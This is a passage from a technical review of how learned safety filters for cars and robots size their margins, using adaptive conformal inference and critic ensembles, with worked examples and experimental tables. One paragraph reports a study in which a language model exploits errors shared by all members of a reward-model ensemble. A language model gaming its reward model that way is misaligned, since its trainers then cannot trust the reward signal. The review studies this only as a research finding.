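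Ordinary ACI can also adapt slowly because errors made by earlier versions of the model stay in the calibration set even after the model has improved. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026; first released in 2025) proposes recomputing all recent errors with the current model whenever a new observation arrives. Each past observation's error is based on the prediction the model would make if it had been fitted without that observation. Jun and Ohn tested the method on simulated data whose underlying relationship changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps. The table compares it with the same regression model and ACI update with old errors left unchanged. Target coverage was 90%.

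| Simulated data | Old errors kept: coverage / width | Old errors recomputed: coverage / width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relationship | 95.5% / 4.13 | 90.5% / 2.89 |
| Nonlinear relationship | 93.7% / 2.63 | 90.3% / 2.13 |

The ranges were 30% narrower in the first case and 19% narrower in the second, with coverage closer to the target. On electricity prices, crime rates and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis, coverage stayed nearly constant, while the competing methods' coverage dropped sharply and then recovered gradually.

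The speed depends on using a type of regression that has a formula for computing all the leave-one-out predictions without refitting. A neural network critic has no such formula. The coverage guarantee is also still the same as ACI's, which applies to average coverage over the long run.

### Guarantees for individual steps

Liang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a guarantee at each step. They measure the gap at each step between the target and the probability of coverage given everything observed so far, then add up these gaps. If the target is 80% and a method's coverage alternates between 100% and 60%, its average coverage is exactly on target, but its average gap is 20 percentage points.

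Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds, each three times as long as the last. It keeps its quantile fixed within a round and recomputes it at the end from that round's data. If the number of misses in some recent stretch is too far from the target to be due to chance, it ends the round early and restarts with short rounds, so it soon uses only data from after the change. If the data change abruptly N times in T steps, the total gap is at most about √((N + 1)·T), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method of this type can do essentially better. For three changes in 10,000 steps, this bound gives an average gap of about two percentage points.

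However, the proof requires independent observations, and successive states of a car are not independent. The probability at each step is still an average over the states the car might be in, so it does not distinguish a state near an obstacle from one on open ground. The detector detects a change from an unusual number of misses, so the range must be wrong for some steps before the change is detected.

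Controlling the average miss rate also conflicts with being accurate at each step. A perfectly calibrated range that missed 20% of the time at random would have a miss count with a standard deviation of 40 after 10,000 steps. In the worked example, ACI keeps the count between 17 below target and 5 above it, which it can do only by repeatedly departing from the ideal range, even when nothing is drifting.

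*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that, on independent data without drift, a method can match the step-by-step accuracy of split conformal prediction if the permitted deviation of its miss rate over T steps shrinks no faster than 1/√T. Any tighter limit makes it less accurate. The method that achieves the best possible rate uses split conformal prediction until the miss count is about to leave its permitted band, then outputs an infinite range to force a hit or an empty one to force a miss.

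A safety filter has no reason to force a miss. Gui and colleagues also allow different limits on having too many misses and too few, and the resulting penalty depends on the looser limit. An engineer could therefore limit only the excess of misses without worsening the rate. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep ranges accurate and informative under drift while enforcing such a limit.

All these methods need to observe the true value after each prediction. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) relaxes this requirement to partial feedback and also gives a long-run guarantee. A safety filter often lacks even partial feedback, because it does not observe the backup policy's result while the nominal policy is in control.

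### Near misses and irreversible failures

A volatility forecaster can tolerate misses and learn from them. If the true volatility falls outside Tuesday's range, Wednesday's range is wider, and the error does the same harm whether it comes early or late in the year. When a car's miss leads to a collision, the run may end before later hits can balance the miss. In that case, the long-run average includes predictions the car never gets to make.

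The usual reply is that a miss need not be a collision. Suppose a model predicts that the car will be 3 metres from an obstacle at the next step, the margin is 1 metre, and the actual distance is 1.5 metres. The error exceeds the margin, so ACI records a miss and widens the next range, but the car has hit nothing. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this a "benign failure" and use it to make the controller more cautious. Huriot and colleagues likewise treat early violations as feedback. They add that a negative learned value does not prove that failure is inevitable, because the value is only an approximation. That is true, but for the same reason a positive value does not prove that the car is safe.

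Whether near misses help depends on how many the car has before it hits something. With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and α(t) starting at 0.2, if the error keeps growing beyond all past errors, the range misses six times before it becomes infinite. It stays infinite for only four steps, until α(t) is back at 0, and the next finite range can miss again. A larger λ would make the range infinite after fewer misses, but would cause more needless interventions in calm conditions.

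Wu and colleagues criticise standard ACI for responding identically to a near miss and a catastrophe. In their version, a miss that coincides with a violation of the safety constraint counts as 1 + β·c instead of 1, where c is the severity of the violation from 0 to 1 and β sets how much severity matters. With β = 5, a miss with the worst possible violation would lower α(t) by 0.29 instead of 0.04, enough to take it from 0.2 to below zero. In their experiments, this gave fewer and less severe violations than standard ACI. But a near miss has c = 0 and gets the ordinary correction, so the larger correction applies only after a violation.

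Near misses also have to be visible in the score. If the score is the distance to an obstacle, a growing error shows up while some distance remains. If it is a critic's TD residual, the error may not show up at all. In the earlier example, an overestimate grew until impact while every residual stayed at zero, so ACI would have counted every step as covered and narrowed the margin.

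## A safety filter that sets its margin from its own residuals

Huriot and colleagues built Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) for the car among two obstacles. It replaces the fixed margin with one that adaptive conformal inference computes from the critic's TD residuals during the drive. This is the most direct attempt to size a critic's margin from the critic's own errors. It needs only the critic's existing scores and the current distance to the nearest obstacle, without rollouts or a second critic.

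### The score and the threshold

After each step, ACoFi compares the critic's score for the action the car took with a target that uses the next observation. Write V(s′) for the critic's best score in the next state. Then

R = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), V(s′) }

nonconformity score = max{ Q(s, a) − R, 0 }

R is the target from the discounted safety backup, so Q − R is the TD residual. The score is this residual with negative values set to zero, because an action that turned out better than the critic predicted needs no extra margin. Adaptive conformal inference computes a quantile q of the past scores and predicts that R will be at least Q − q.

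The filter is meant to keep the next state's score at or above a small constant ε. Since the minimum in R cannot exceed V(s′), R is at most (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·V(s′). So if R is at least (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·ε, then V(s′) must be at least ε. Replacing R by its predicted lower limit, Q − q, gives the test. The nominal policy acts if

Q(s, nominal action) ≥ q + γ·ε + (1 − γ)·l(s)

and otherwise the backup policy acts.

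Only q comes from the residuals. The last term compensates for discounting, which adds a little of the current distance to every score. Even when q is zero, ACoFi is stricter than the fixed filter whenever the car is more than ε away from an obstacle. With γ = 0.98 and ε = 0.1, for example, the threshold at 5 metres is 0.098 + 0.1 = 0.198, almost twice the fixed margin of 0.1. This makes the experiments below harder to interpret.

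### The algorithm, step by step

At every step, ACoFi does the following.

1. The car carries out the chosen command, and the world model encodes the new picture.
2. ACoFi computes R and the nonconformity score for that command, whichever policy chose it.
3. If the score exceeds q, the step is a miss; otherwise it is a hit. ACoFi updates α(t) accordingly.
4. ACoFi stores the score and recomputes q from all n stored scores, using the split conformal formula with α(t) in place of α.
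5. It applies the threshold test to the nominal policy's next command.

If α(t) is below 1/(n + 1), q is infinite and the backup policy takes over. If α(t) is above 1, q is zero. The experiments used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If α(t) also starts at 0.2, the backup policy is in control for three or four steps near the beginning, until there are enough scores for a finite q.

For example, suppose ACoFi has stored 19 scores, of which fourteen are 0 and the others are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.30. With α(t) = 0.2, q is the 16th smallest score, 0.03.

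| Distance l | q | Threshold | Nominal action's score | Policy that acts | R | Nonconformity score | New α(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.030 | 0.208 | 0.50 | nominal | 0.472 | 0.028 (hit) | 0.21 |
| 3.8 | 0.030 | 0.204 | 0.40 | nominal | 0.321 | 0.079 (miss) | 0.17 |
| 3.6 | 0.079 | 0.249 | 0.24 | backup | 0.337 | 0 (hit) | 0.18 |

At 3.8 metres the critic scored the nominal command 0.40, but the best score in the next state was 0.25. This miss raised q to 0.079, so the next nominal command, which scored 0.24, failed the test. A fixed margin of 0.1 would have let it through. The backup policy's command scored 0.25 and led to a state with a best score of 0.27, so that step was a hit and q fell to 0.05.

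### What the theorem bounds

Before each step, ACoFi can compute a lower bound on the critic's next score:

B = ( Q(s, a) − q − (1 − γ)·l(s) ) / γ

Under the theorem, V(s′) ≥ B holds on at least a fraction 1 − α of the T steps, up to an error that shrinks like 1/T. This is because whenever V(s′) is below B, R is below Q − q, so the step is a miss, and adaptive conformal inference limits the number of misses. In the run above, B at 3.8 metres was 0.30 and V(s′) was 0.25, so the bound failed there.

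V(s′) is the critic's own score, and the theorem does not involve the true safety value. In an extreme case, a critic could give 1.0 to every action in every state. As long as the car is at least 1 metre from an obstacle, R = 0.02·l + 0.98 would then be at least 1.0, so the nonconformity score would be zero.

Suppose that, after the start-up steps, the car drives straight at an obstacle from 9 metres away and covers 0.2 metres per step. The next 41 scores are all zero. At 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 metres, R equals the distance, and the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These four misses do not raise q, because more than 90% of the stored scores are zero. The threshold never exceeds 0.278, so the critic's 1.0 always passes, and the car hits the obstacle with the nominal policy in control. Four of the 45 steps were misses, about 9%, which is well within the permitted 20%.

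A trained critic would not be this crude, but it can have a milder form of the same defect. If it overestimates every value by 1.0, its residuals are only 0.02 while the danger is still ahead. *When World Models Lie* later tested a car entering a slippery zone and found that ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps.

A long series of zero scores also makes ACoFi slower to react afterwards. Once α(t) exceeds 1, the original method of Gibbs and Candès forces a miss, whereas ACoFi sets q to zero. This avoids pointless misses, but a zero score still counts as a hit, so α(t) can keep rising. After 1,000 zero scores, α(t) would be 10.2, and q could not rise above zero until after at least 230 misses in a row. These misses would not violate the theorem, which limits only the excess of misses over 20% of the whole run.

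This build-up happens only if fewer than one score in five is positive for a long time, which may be rare for a critic whose residuals vary in sign. Capping α(t) at 1 would prevent it without weakening the limit on misses. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction. If its threshold falls below zero, the next update raises it whether or not the prediction was wrong.

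### Misses while the nominal policy drives

Huriot and colleagues draw a corollary from the theorem. The nominal policy acts only when B is at least ε, so a nominal action that leads to a score below ε must be a miss. They correctly infer that, in the long run, such actions make up at most a share α of all steps. They then conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps taken by the nominal policy will keep the score above ε. This does not follow, because the theorem's average also includes the steps taken by the backup policy.

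In the second experiment, with α = 0.2, the backup policy was in control for about 424 of 1,000 steps. The theorem allows about 200 misses across all 1,000 steps. If they all fell on the 576 steps under the nominal policy, the miss rate on those steps would be 35%. Backup steps with an infinite q can never be misses, and each one raises α(t), which allows more misses later. If the backup policy were in control four-fifths of the time, every nominal step could be a miss under the theorem.

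The 35% is an upper bound, because a miss does not necessarily take the score below ε. The rate in the experiment was far lower. The score was negative on only 36 steps, which is about 6% of the nominal policy's steps even if all 36 followed nominal actions. So the flaw is in the guarantee, not in this result.

This is another form of the selection problem described earlier, which statisticians call selective coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues address it by computing the quantile from selected cases only. Humbert and colleagues do this online, updating their threshold only on selected steps, and prove a limit on the miss rate among those steps that holds for any sequence of data. ACoFi would have to update only after nominal actions, which would give the 80% stated in the corollary.

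However, such a filter could get stuck. Humbert and colleagues analyse a rule much like ACoFi's, which selects a case only if the lower end of the case's predicted range exceeds a benchmark. If the margin becomes so large that no case qualifies, the updates stop and the margin stays where it is, so the backup policy would drive for the rest of the trip. Humbert and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind runs this risk if it keeps the guarantee on arbitrary data and still gives useful ranges. They suggest restarting the procedure when it gets stuck. ACoFi avoids the problem because it counts backup steps as hits, which invalidates the corollary but also brings the margin down again and lets the nominal policy regain control.

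### The two experiments

Huriot and colleagues trained the car's world model on trajectories from a random policy, with constant speed and exact steering. They then tested the filters under four conditions: unchanged dynamics, random speed, random steering, and both together. The speed disturbance was a new random amount at every step, up to the normal speed in either direction. The steering disturbance was up to 0.05 radians either way, as large as a full steering command. They did 16 runs per condition, with the same disturbances for every filter. A run took about 600 steps, in which the car reached the goal five times.

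The table gives averages per run. A step counts as unsafe if the critic's best score is not above 0.1.

| Condition | No filter: unsafe steps / lowest score | Fixed margin: unsafe steps / lowest score / backup steps | ACoFi: unsafe steps / lowest score / backup steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.0 / −1.311 | 1.2 / 0.040 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.194 / 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 / −1.346 | 3.8 / −0.087 / 13.9 | 2.0 / 0.158 / 22.2 |
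| Random steering | 19.9 / −1.625 | 4.8 / −0.277 / 18.4 | 1.7 / 0.000 / 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 / −1.801 | 3.4 / −0.196 / 18.2 | 2.4 / 0.001 / 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed-margin filter under every condition, and the car still reached all its goals. But ACoFi also used the backup policy more, as a fixed filter with a larger ε would have. Huriot and colleagues compared it only with a fixed filter at ε = 0.1.

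ACoFi also used the backup policy for about as many steps with disturbed dynamics (22.2 to 25.7) as with unchanged dynamics (22.3), while the fixed filter's use rose from 10.2 steps to as much as 18.4. If the residuals caused most of ACoFi's extra caution, its use of the backup policy would probably have risen more. Some of that caution probably comes from the distance term in the threshold and from the start-up steps, neither of which depends on the size of the residuals.

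The disturbances were also easy to detect from residuals. They were independent from step to step and averaged zero, so they tended to change the critic's successive scores in different directions. A car that always ran faster than in training would be a harder test.

In the second environment, the CarGoal benchmark, a car must reach a goal among obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for its *Goal* tasks lists ten fixed hazards and ten movable vases at the level Huriot and colleagues used. Camera images are the car's only input. Its nominal policy learned to reach goals without regard for safety, and the critic learned from 2,000 of that policy's trajectories. Once a filter intervenes, the car visits different states, and Huriot and colleagues observed that the critic was wrong in some of them.

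They ran each filter 25 times for 1,000 steps, with ε = 0.01. Here a step is unsafe if the critic's score is negative.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Lowest score | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | −0.294 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed margin | 140.1 | −0.107 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | −0.090 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | −0.075 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
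| ACoFi, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | −0.066 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | −0.077 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | −0.060 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi reduced unsafe steps by 61% to 86% compared with the fixed margin, while using the backup policy about as often. This is better evidence than the first experiment, since more frequent intervention can't explain the difference. Both kinds of filter reduced the goals reached from nearly six per run to about one. The fixed filter reached 29 goals in its 25 runs and the ACoFi settings reached between 20 and 33, but these differences are too small to rank the filters by goals reached.

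The large drop in unsafe steps at α = 0.5 is puzzling because q is probably close to zero there. At that setting q is roughly the median score, and all negative residuals count as zero. Yet there were 86 fewer unsafe steps than with the fixed margin, compared with 120 fewer at the strictest setting. The distance term may account for much of this drop, since at a distance of 1 it adds 0.02 to the threshold, twice ε. Testing ACoFi with q held at zero would show whether it does, but the experiments did not include that version.

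### Safety scores from the same critic

Both safety measures in these tables come from the learned critic. The filter intervenes when the critic's score gets low, and the backup policy chooses the command with the highest score, so the filter acts directly on the score used to evaluate it. A collision in a state that the critic overrates would not count as unsafe. The constant critic from the earlier example would have had no unsafe steps, even though the car crashed. Goals reached and collisions with the outer walls are independent measures. The car never hit the outer walls, but the tables do not include collisions with obstacles.

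The simulators could have supplied them. Safety-Gymnasium records a cost when the agent enters a hazard, touches a vase or sets one in motion. The first car has only three state variables (two coordinates and a heading), few enough to compute the true safety value on a grid.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) had used such outside measures in the same two settings in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. Tabbara and Sibai also co-wrote the ACoFi paper. The earlier study tested fixed-threshold filters with six image encoders over 50 episodes each, and counted the states in which the car had failed. In the first setting, the car had 8.18 failure states per episode without a filter. When the encoder stayed frozen during the critic's training, four of the six filters increased that number. The highest count was 9.80, with DINO, a general-purpose vision model whose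 features the ACoFi world model was designed to use. In CarGoal, the car had 57.70 failure states with the frozen DINO filter, compared with 61.06 without a filter.

Once the encoders were fine-tuned, all six filters reduced failures in both settings, and the best one lowered the first car's count to 0.60. The critics in the two papers were trained differently, so these figures can't replace ACoFi's missing collision counts. But Tabbara and colleagues did find that a car with this general type of filter can be no safer than the same car without one.

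Huriot and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the guarantee "soft" and do not certify the backup policy. They also state their assumption that errors observed in the critic during use correlate with changes in true safety. If so, ACoFi becomes more cautious as the danger increases. They add that ACoFi can keep its adaptation between tasks that share the same source of uncertainty, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones.

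The assumption is reasonable for a sudden disturbance. If a gust pushes the car towards an obstacle, the next image shows the car closer to it, the critic's score drops, and the residual grows. The assumption fails when the critic makes the same error on the states before and after the step. In the MuJoCo tests, data from a noisier policy sometimes reversed the correlation. Carrying the adaptation over to later tasks would not correct such an error, and after many zero scores it would also carry over an inflated α(t).

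### Information from outside the critic

ACoFi receives some information that the critic did not produce. The world model encodes s′ from a real picture taken after the car has moved, so the critic scores a state that the car reached. The present distance l also comes from outside the critic, from the simulator for the first car and from lidar readings in CarGoal. A car on a real road would need a sensor for this distance or a learned estimate, which would have its own errors.

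The measured distance has a weight of only 2% in the target while the danger is still ahead, and, as in the earlier example of a constant offset, the residual reaches the full overestimate only from the closest approach onwards. ACoFi stores this residual if the car survives, but it may not affect the quantile. Suppose that 30 of 600 stored scores come from closest approaches and equal 1.0, and the other 570 equal 0.02. With α(t) = 0.2, q is the 481st smallest score, so the residuals add only 0.02 to the threshold even though 30 of them match the true size of the error.

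## Ensembles of critics and classifiers under distribution shift

Unlike a TD residual, ensemble disagreement is available before the car moves. The filter scores the proposed action with several critics and uses the spread of their scores as a measure of uncertainty. In the most common design, a deep ensemble, the networks share an architecture, a dataset and a training objective, and differ only in their random starting weights.

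Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights should disagree where data are thin. Training pulls their scores towards the same targets on recorded states and actions, but elsewhere each network's score depends on how its starting weights extend the fit. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested this with ten critics for HalfCheetah in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Throughout training, the critics' scores varied more for random actions than for actions from the policy that had collected the data.

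However, the spread contains only the part of the error that differs between members. Write each member's score as the true value, plus a shared error b, plus an individual error that averages zero over the ensemble. Then

average squared error = b² + variance of the members' scores

Suppose five critics score an action at 1.90, 1.96, 2.00, 2.03 and 2.11, and the true value is −1.0. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the shared error is 3.0 and the average squared error is 9.005. The variance accounts for 0.005 of that, or about 0.05%. A filter would have to subtract 43 standard deviations from the mean to reach the true value.

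Taking the lowest score instead of the mean lowers the estimate only to 1.90, and adding critics barely helps. If the scores are normally distributed, an approximation that An and colleagues use puts the lowest of 500 scores at 1.79, about three standard deviations below the mean. More critics give a better estimate of the average critic's score, but they don't correct an error that the critics share. For instance, if the recorded drives contain no fast approaches to an obstacle, all five critics may extrapolate from slow approaches in the same way. The same limit applies to disagreement among the predictors in a world model.

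### Image classifiers

Image classifiers are easier to test than critics because every test image has a correct label. The best-known test is in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues. They trained classifiers on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five levels of severity. They also used rotated and shifted handwritten digits, as well as text and advertising data.

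Ovadia and colleagues mainly studied calibration. A well-calibrated classifier correctly labels, for example, 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. They compared a plain network with several remedies, including dropout (switching off random parts of the network), approximate Bayesian methods, ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy.

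Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted images and under mild corruption. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and other methods did much better. A split conformal margin has a similar problem, since it is also a number fitted to data from the old conditions. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method, including ensembles, became less well calibrated as the shift increased.

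Later work has somewhat weakened the case for ensembles. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some newer architectures were well calibrated without an ensemble and kept their calibration better under shift. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's robustness and uncertainty estimates. It also found that differences between an ensemble's members contributed little to the quality of those estimates on unfamiliar data. So the ensembles of 2019 may have done well mainly because averaging ten networks gives better predictions. That would be good for a classifier, but it would be weak support for using the members' disagreement to size a safety margin.

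*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses an ensemble of classifiers as safety critics, trained to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for a fixed number of steps. A horizon of half a second worked best. Each critic learned partly from rollout labels and partly from its own next score. The safety score averages the predictions of the most pessimistic members, so greater disagreement tends to lower it.

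The filter also uses the spread in a second way, which works in the opposite direction. If the robot's proposed action falls short of the safety condition by d, the filter changes the action by

d · a / ( ‖a‖² + σ²/λ )

where a is the direction in which the predicted safety rises fastest, σ is the standard deviation of the critics' predictions, and λ sets the penalty for leaving part of the shortfall uncorrected. With ‖a‖² = 1 and λ = 1, the filter makes the full correction when σ is 0 and half of it when σ is 1. Ju and colleagues want to permit larger violations only where the critic is uncertain, since its advice is then less reliable. A safety margin does the reverse and demands more caution when uncertainty is high.

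The robot learned on flat ground and faced pushes, action noise and uneven terrain in the tests. It succeeded more often than robots with no filter or a more short-sighted one. These results compare whole controllers, so they do not isolate the effect of the ensemble's spread. In an example run, the spread peaked when the predicted safety dropped, but both curves came from the same ensemble, so they do not show how large the prediction error was at those moments.

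### Shared and independent training targets

Most critics are trained on targets that contain a critic's own score for the next state, rather than on labels from rollouts. With an ensemble, the designer has to choose which member's score to use. Many methods compute one pessimistic target, such as one based on the lowest next-state score in the ensemble, and train every member towards it. The alternative is to train each member using its own next-state score and combine the scores only after training.

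The spread depends heavily on whether each network learns from its own next score or all of them learn from one common target. Suppose each network's fit is off by its own constant amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across the ensemble. If each network learns from its own next score, these offsets build up, and with γ = 0.98 and the danger far ahead, the standard deviation of the final scores is 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5. With a common target, it stays at 0.01. An offset of 0.06 shared by all the networks adds 3.0 to every score without changing the spread, with either kind of target.

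Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a further problem with shared targets. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and defined the pessimistic score as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. For infinitely wide networks, a standard simplification in theory, they could write down the penalty that results from each choice:

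- independent targets: penalty = √E[ (B·e)² ]
- shared targets: penalty = B·√E[ e² ]

Here e is the part of a network's prediction that remains from its random starting weights, E averages over networks, and the matrix B adds up the effects of successive training targets. With independent targets, the calculation combines the errors before taking their size, so the penalty can never be negative. Shared targets reverse that order, and because B can contain negative numbers, the penalty can then be negative.

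For example, suppose that for one action, B weights the action's own error by 1 and another action's error by −0.6, and that these errors have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. With shared targets, the penalty is 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. Subtracting it raises the score by 0.1, so an estimate meant to be pessimistic is optimistic. With independent targets and uncorrelated errors, the penalty is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36.

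To see whether this could happen outside the theory's special case, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random datasets, each with five episodes of five steps, and used linear models as critics. They discarded the datasets on which training could diverge. In 221 of the simulations, shared targets gave at least one state-action pair a bonus instead of a penalty.

The same formulas show a limit of independent targets. The recorded rewards appear in the ensemble's mean but in neither penalty, so in this idealised setting the spread depends on which states and actions are in the data, but not on the rewards recorded for them. The spread measures how well the data cover a situation, which may not match the size of the critic's error. The theory covers sums of rewards, so a safety critic's minimum would need its own analysis.

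Ghasemipour and colleagues then tested their method, MSG, which trains each critic independently. In the hardest tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze using recordings of other journeys. The table gives scores out of 100 for MSG and for IQL, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, which avoids scoring actions not in the data.

| Maze data | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
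|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The same system failed completely on the maze tasks when its critics shared targets, although the two versions differed by only two lines of code. On easier running tasks, four critics that shared a mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single critic, while four that shared the lowest score as their target matched MSG. Increasing the number of critics from four to 64 made the lowest-score version much worse on seven of twelve datasets.

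This is strong evidence that independent targets help a policy learn, but the experiments measured the policy's success, not the critics' value errors. MSG also subtracted four or eight standard deviations, whichever worked better on the task. In the five-critic example, subtracting eight would lower the score only from 2.0 to 1.44. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that ensembles could need an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when the data were narrow. If the recordings contain only expert behaviour, the networks have no examples of how badly other actions turn out.

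Independent critics are also slow to train. With 64 separate networks, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute and had worked well for classifiers, but they failed on the maze tasks under most settings.

### Large ensembles whose members are too alike

An and colleagues trained N critics on a shared target, the lowest of the critics' scores, and found that simply increasing N gave very good policies. However, they needed 500 critics on one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, because the critics resembled one another near the data in both their scores and their slopes.

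If the critics agree on a recorded action, their disagreement about a nearby action depends on how differently their scores change along the way. For a small move of size k in one direction,

variance of the scores ≈ k² × variance of the slopes

Suppose five critics give the same, correct score to a recorded steering angle, and their scores rise with slopes of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 as the angle increases. If the angle increases by 0.5, their mean score rises by 0.5, but the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.007. If the true value falls with a slope of −1, the mean score is too high by 1.0, about 140 times the standard deviation.

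An and colleagues built EDAC to fix this. It adds a training penalty when the critics' slopes point in similar directions. On the Hopper tasks, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics, compared with 200 to 500 for the plain ensemble. Their average scores over 18 datasets were almost the same, 85.2 for EDAC and 84.5 for the plain ensemble. The plain ensemble may also be hard to reproduce. An and colleagues reported that it scored 100.3 on the Hopper dataset that required 500 critics, but a later table of published results lists 40.8. EDAC's scores on that dataset in the two sources are within 0.1 of each other.

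EDAC's fix makes the critics' spread harder to use for sizing a margin, because the spread now depends partly on the strength of the penalty as well as on a lack of data. An engineer could double the penalty and get a wider spread without any change in the true value error. An and colleagues did not need to resolve this, since they judged the critics by how well the resulting policy performed.

### Policies that seek out errors

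The example has so far treated the action as given, but in a real filter the backup policy picks the action with the highest score, which favours overestimates. Suppose the car's three steering commands all have a true value of −0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The highest of three such errors is 0.42 on average, so the chosen command scores 0.22 on average, although all three lead to a collision. The critic's training target also uses the highest next score, so the overestimate passes to earlier states.

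In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in critics that predict future cost. A policy that tries to reduce cost picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost, so the dangerous error is underestimation. They compared the critics' predictions with true values obtained by averaging the discounted costs of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Two established training methods consistently underestimated costs in several environments. Most work on ensembles lacks such a direct measurement of value error.

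Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states from recent training and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It estimates the critic's current bias from the costs observed in recent runs, then adjusts the extra cost to match. The measured bias moved close to zero, and the policies violated their limits less often. MICE also corrected the underestimation better than a cost critic based on TD3, a method that uses the more pessimistic of two critics.

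Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the memory with a constant extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. The policies performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So a larger fixed correction is not always safer, at least when the policy keeps learning from the corrected values. MICE avoids this problem by basing its correction on observed outcomes, but the policy has to reach unsafe states before MICE can store them. For cars, Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing recordings.

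An ensemble removes only part of this selection effect. Averaging five critics reduces independent errors by a factor of about 2.2 but leaves shared errors unchanged. A policy that picks the action with the best pessimistic score avoids actions on which the critics disagree, so the overestimates it still picks are the ones on which they agree. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and critic scores from 0.1 to 0.9, while another has a true value of −1.0 and scores from 1.90 to 2.11. The pessimistic policy picks the second action.

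Common origins produce shared errors in ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better. Neither kind stopped the language model from exploiting errors, because on some answers all the members were wrong in similar ways.

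### The most pessimistic of four cost critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses an ensemble in a safety filter. The policy adapts to a new task from its recent history without changing its weights, and it has a budget for the total cost of each episode. At every step, four critics predict the future cost of each candidate action. The filter makes an action less likely if the highest prediction for it exceeds the remaining budget.

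Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the critics predict costs of 3, 4, 4.5 and 6. The mean, 4.4, is within the budget, but the highest prediction exceeds it by 1, so the filter multiplies the action's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37, before choosing among the candidates. In their experiments, however, Kwon and colleagues first multiplied the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. Even the smaller factor raises the budget to 6.25, so this action gets no penalty. The larger budget cancels some of the caution that comes from using the highest prediction.

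Kwon and colleagues checked the critics by testing whether each prediction was at least as large as the cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction that followed. They tested both the mean of the four critics and the highest. The table's shortfall is the average amount by which predictions were too low under this test, in the critics' own units.

| Environment | Mean critic: steps passed / shortfall | Highest critic: steps passed / shortfall |
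|---|---|---|
| Grid world (SafeDarkRoom) | 66.7% / 169.0 | 72.2% / 67.19 |
| Point robot | 93.2% / 0.053 | 89.8% / 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% / 11.0 | 89.8% / 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% / 0.257 | 70.5% / 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% / 1.089 | 89.9% / 0.719 |

Using the highest of the four critics' predictions helped in three environments and hurt slightly in the other two. It can hurt because it raises the prediction for the next state as well as the one under test. A larger problem is that the test, like the TD residual, can miss an error that is the same in every state. The discount factor is 0.999, so if all four critics underestimate every future cost by 10, this adds only 0.01 to the shortfall while the episode continues.

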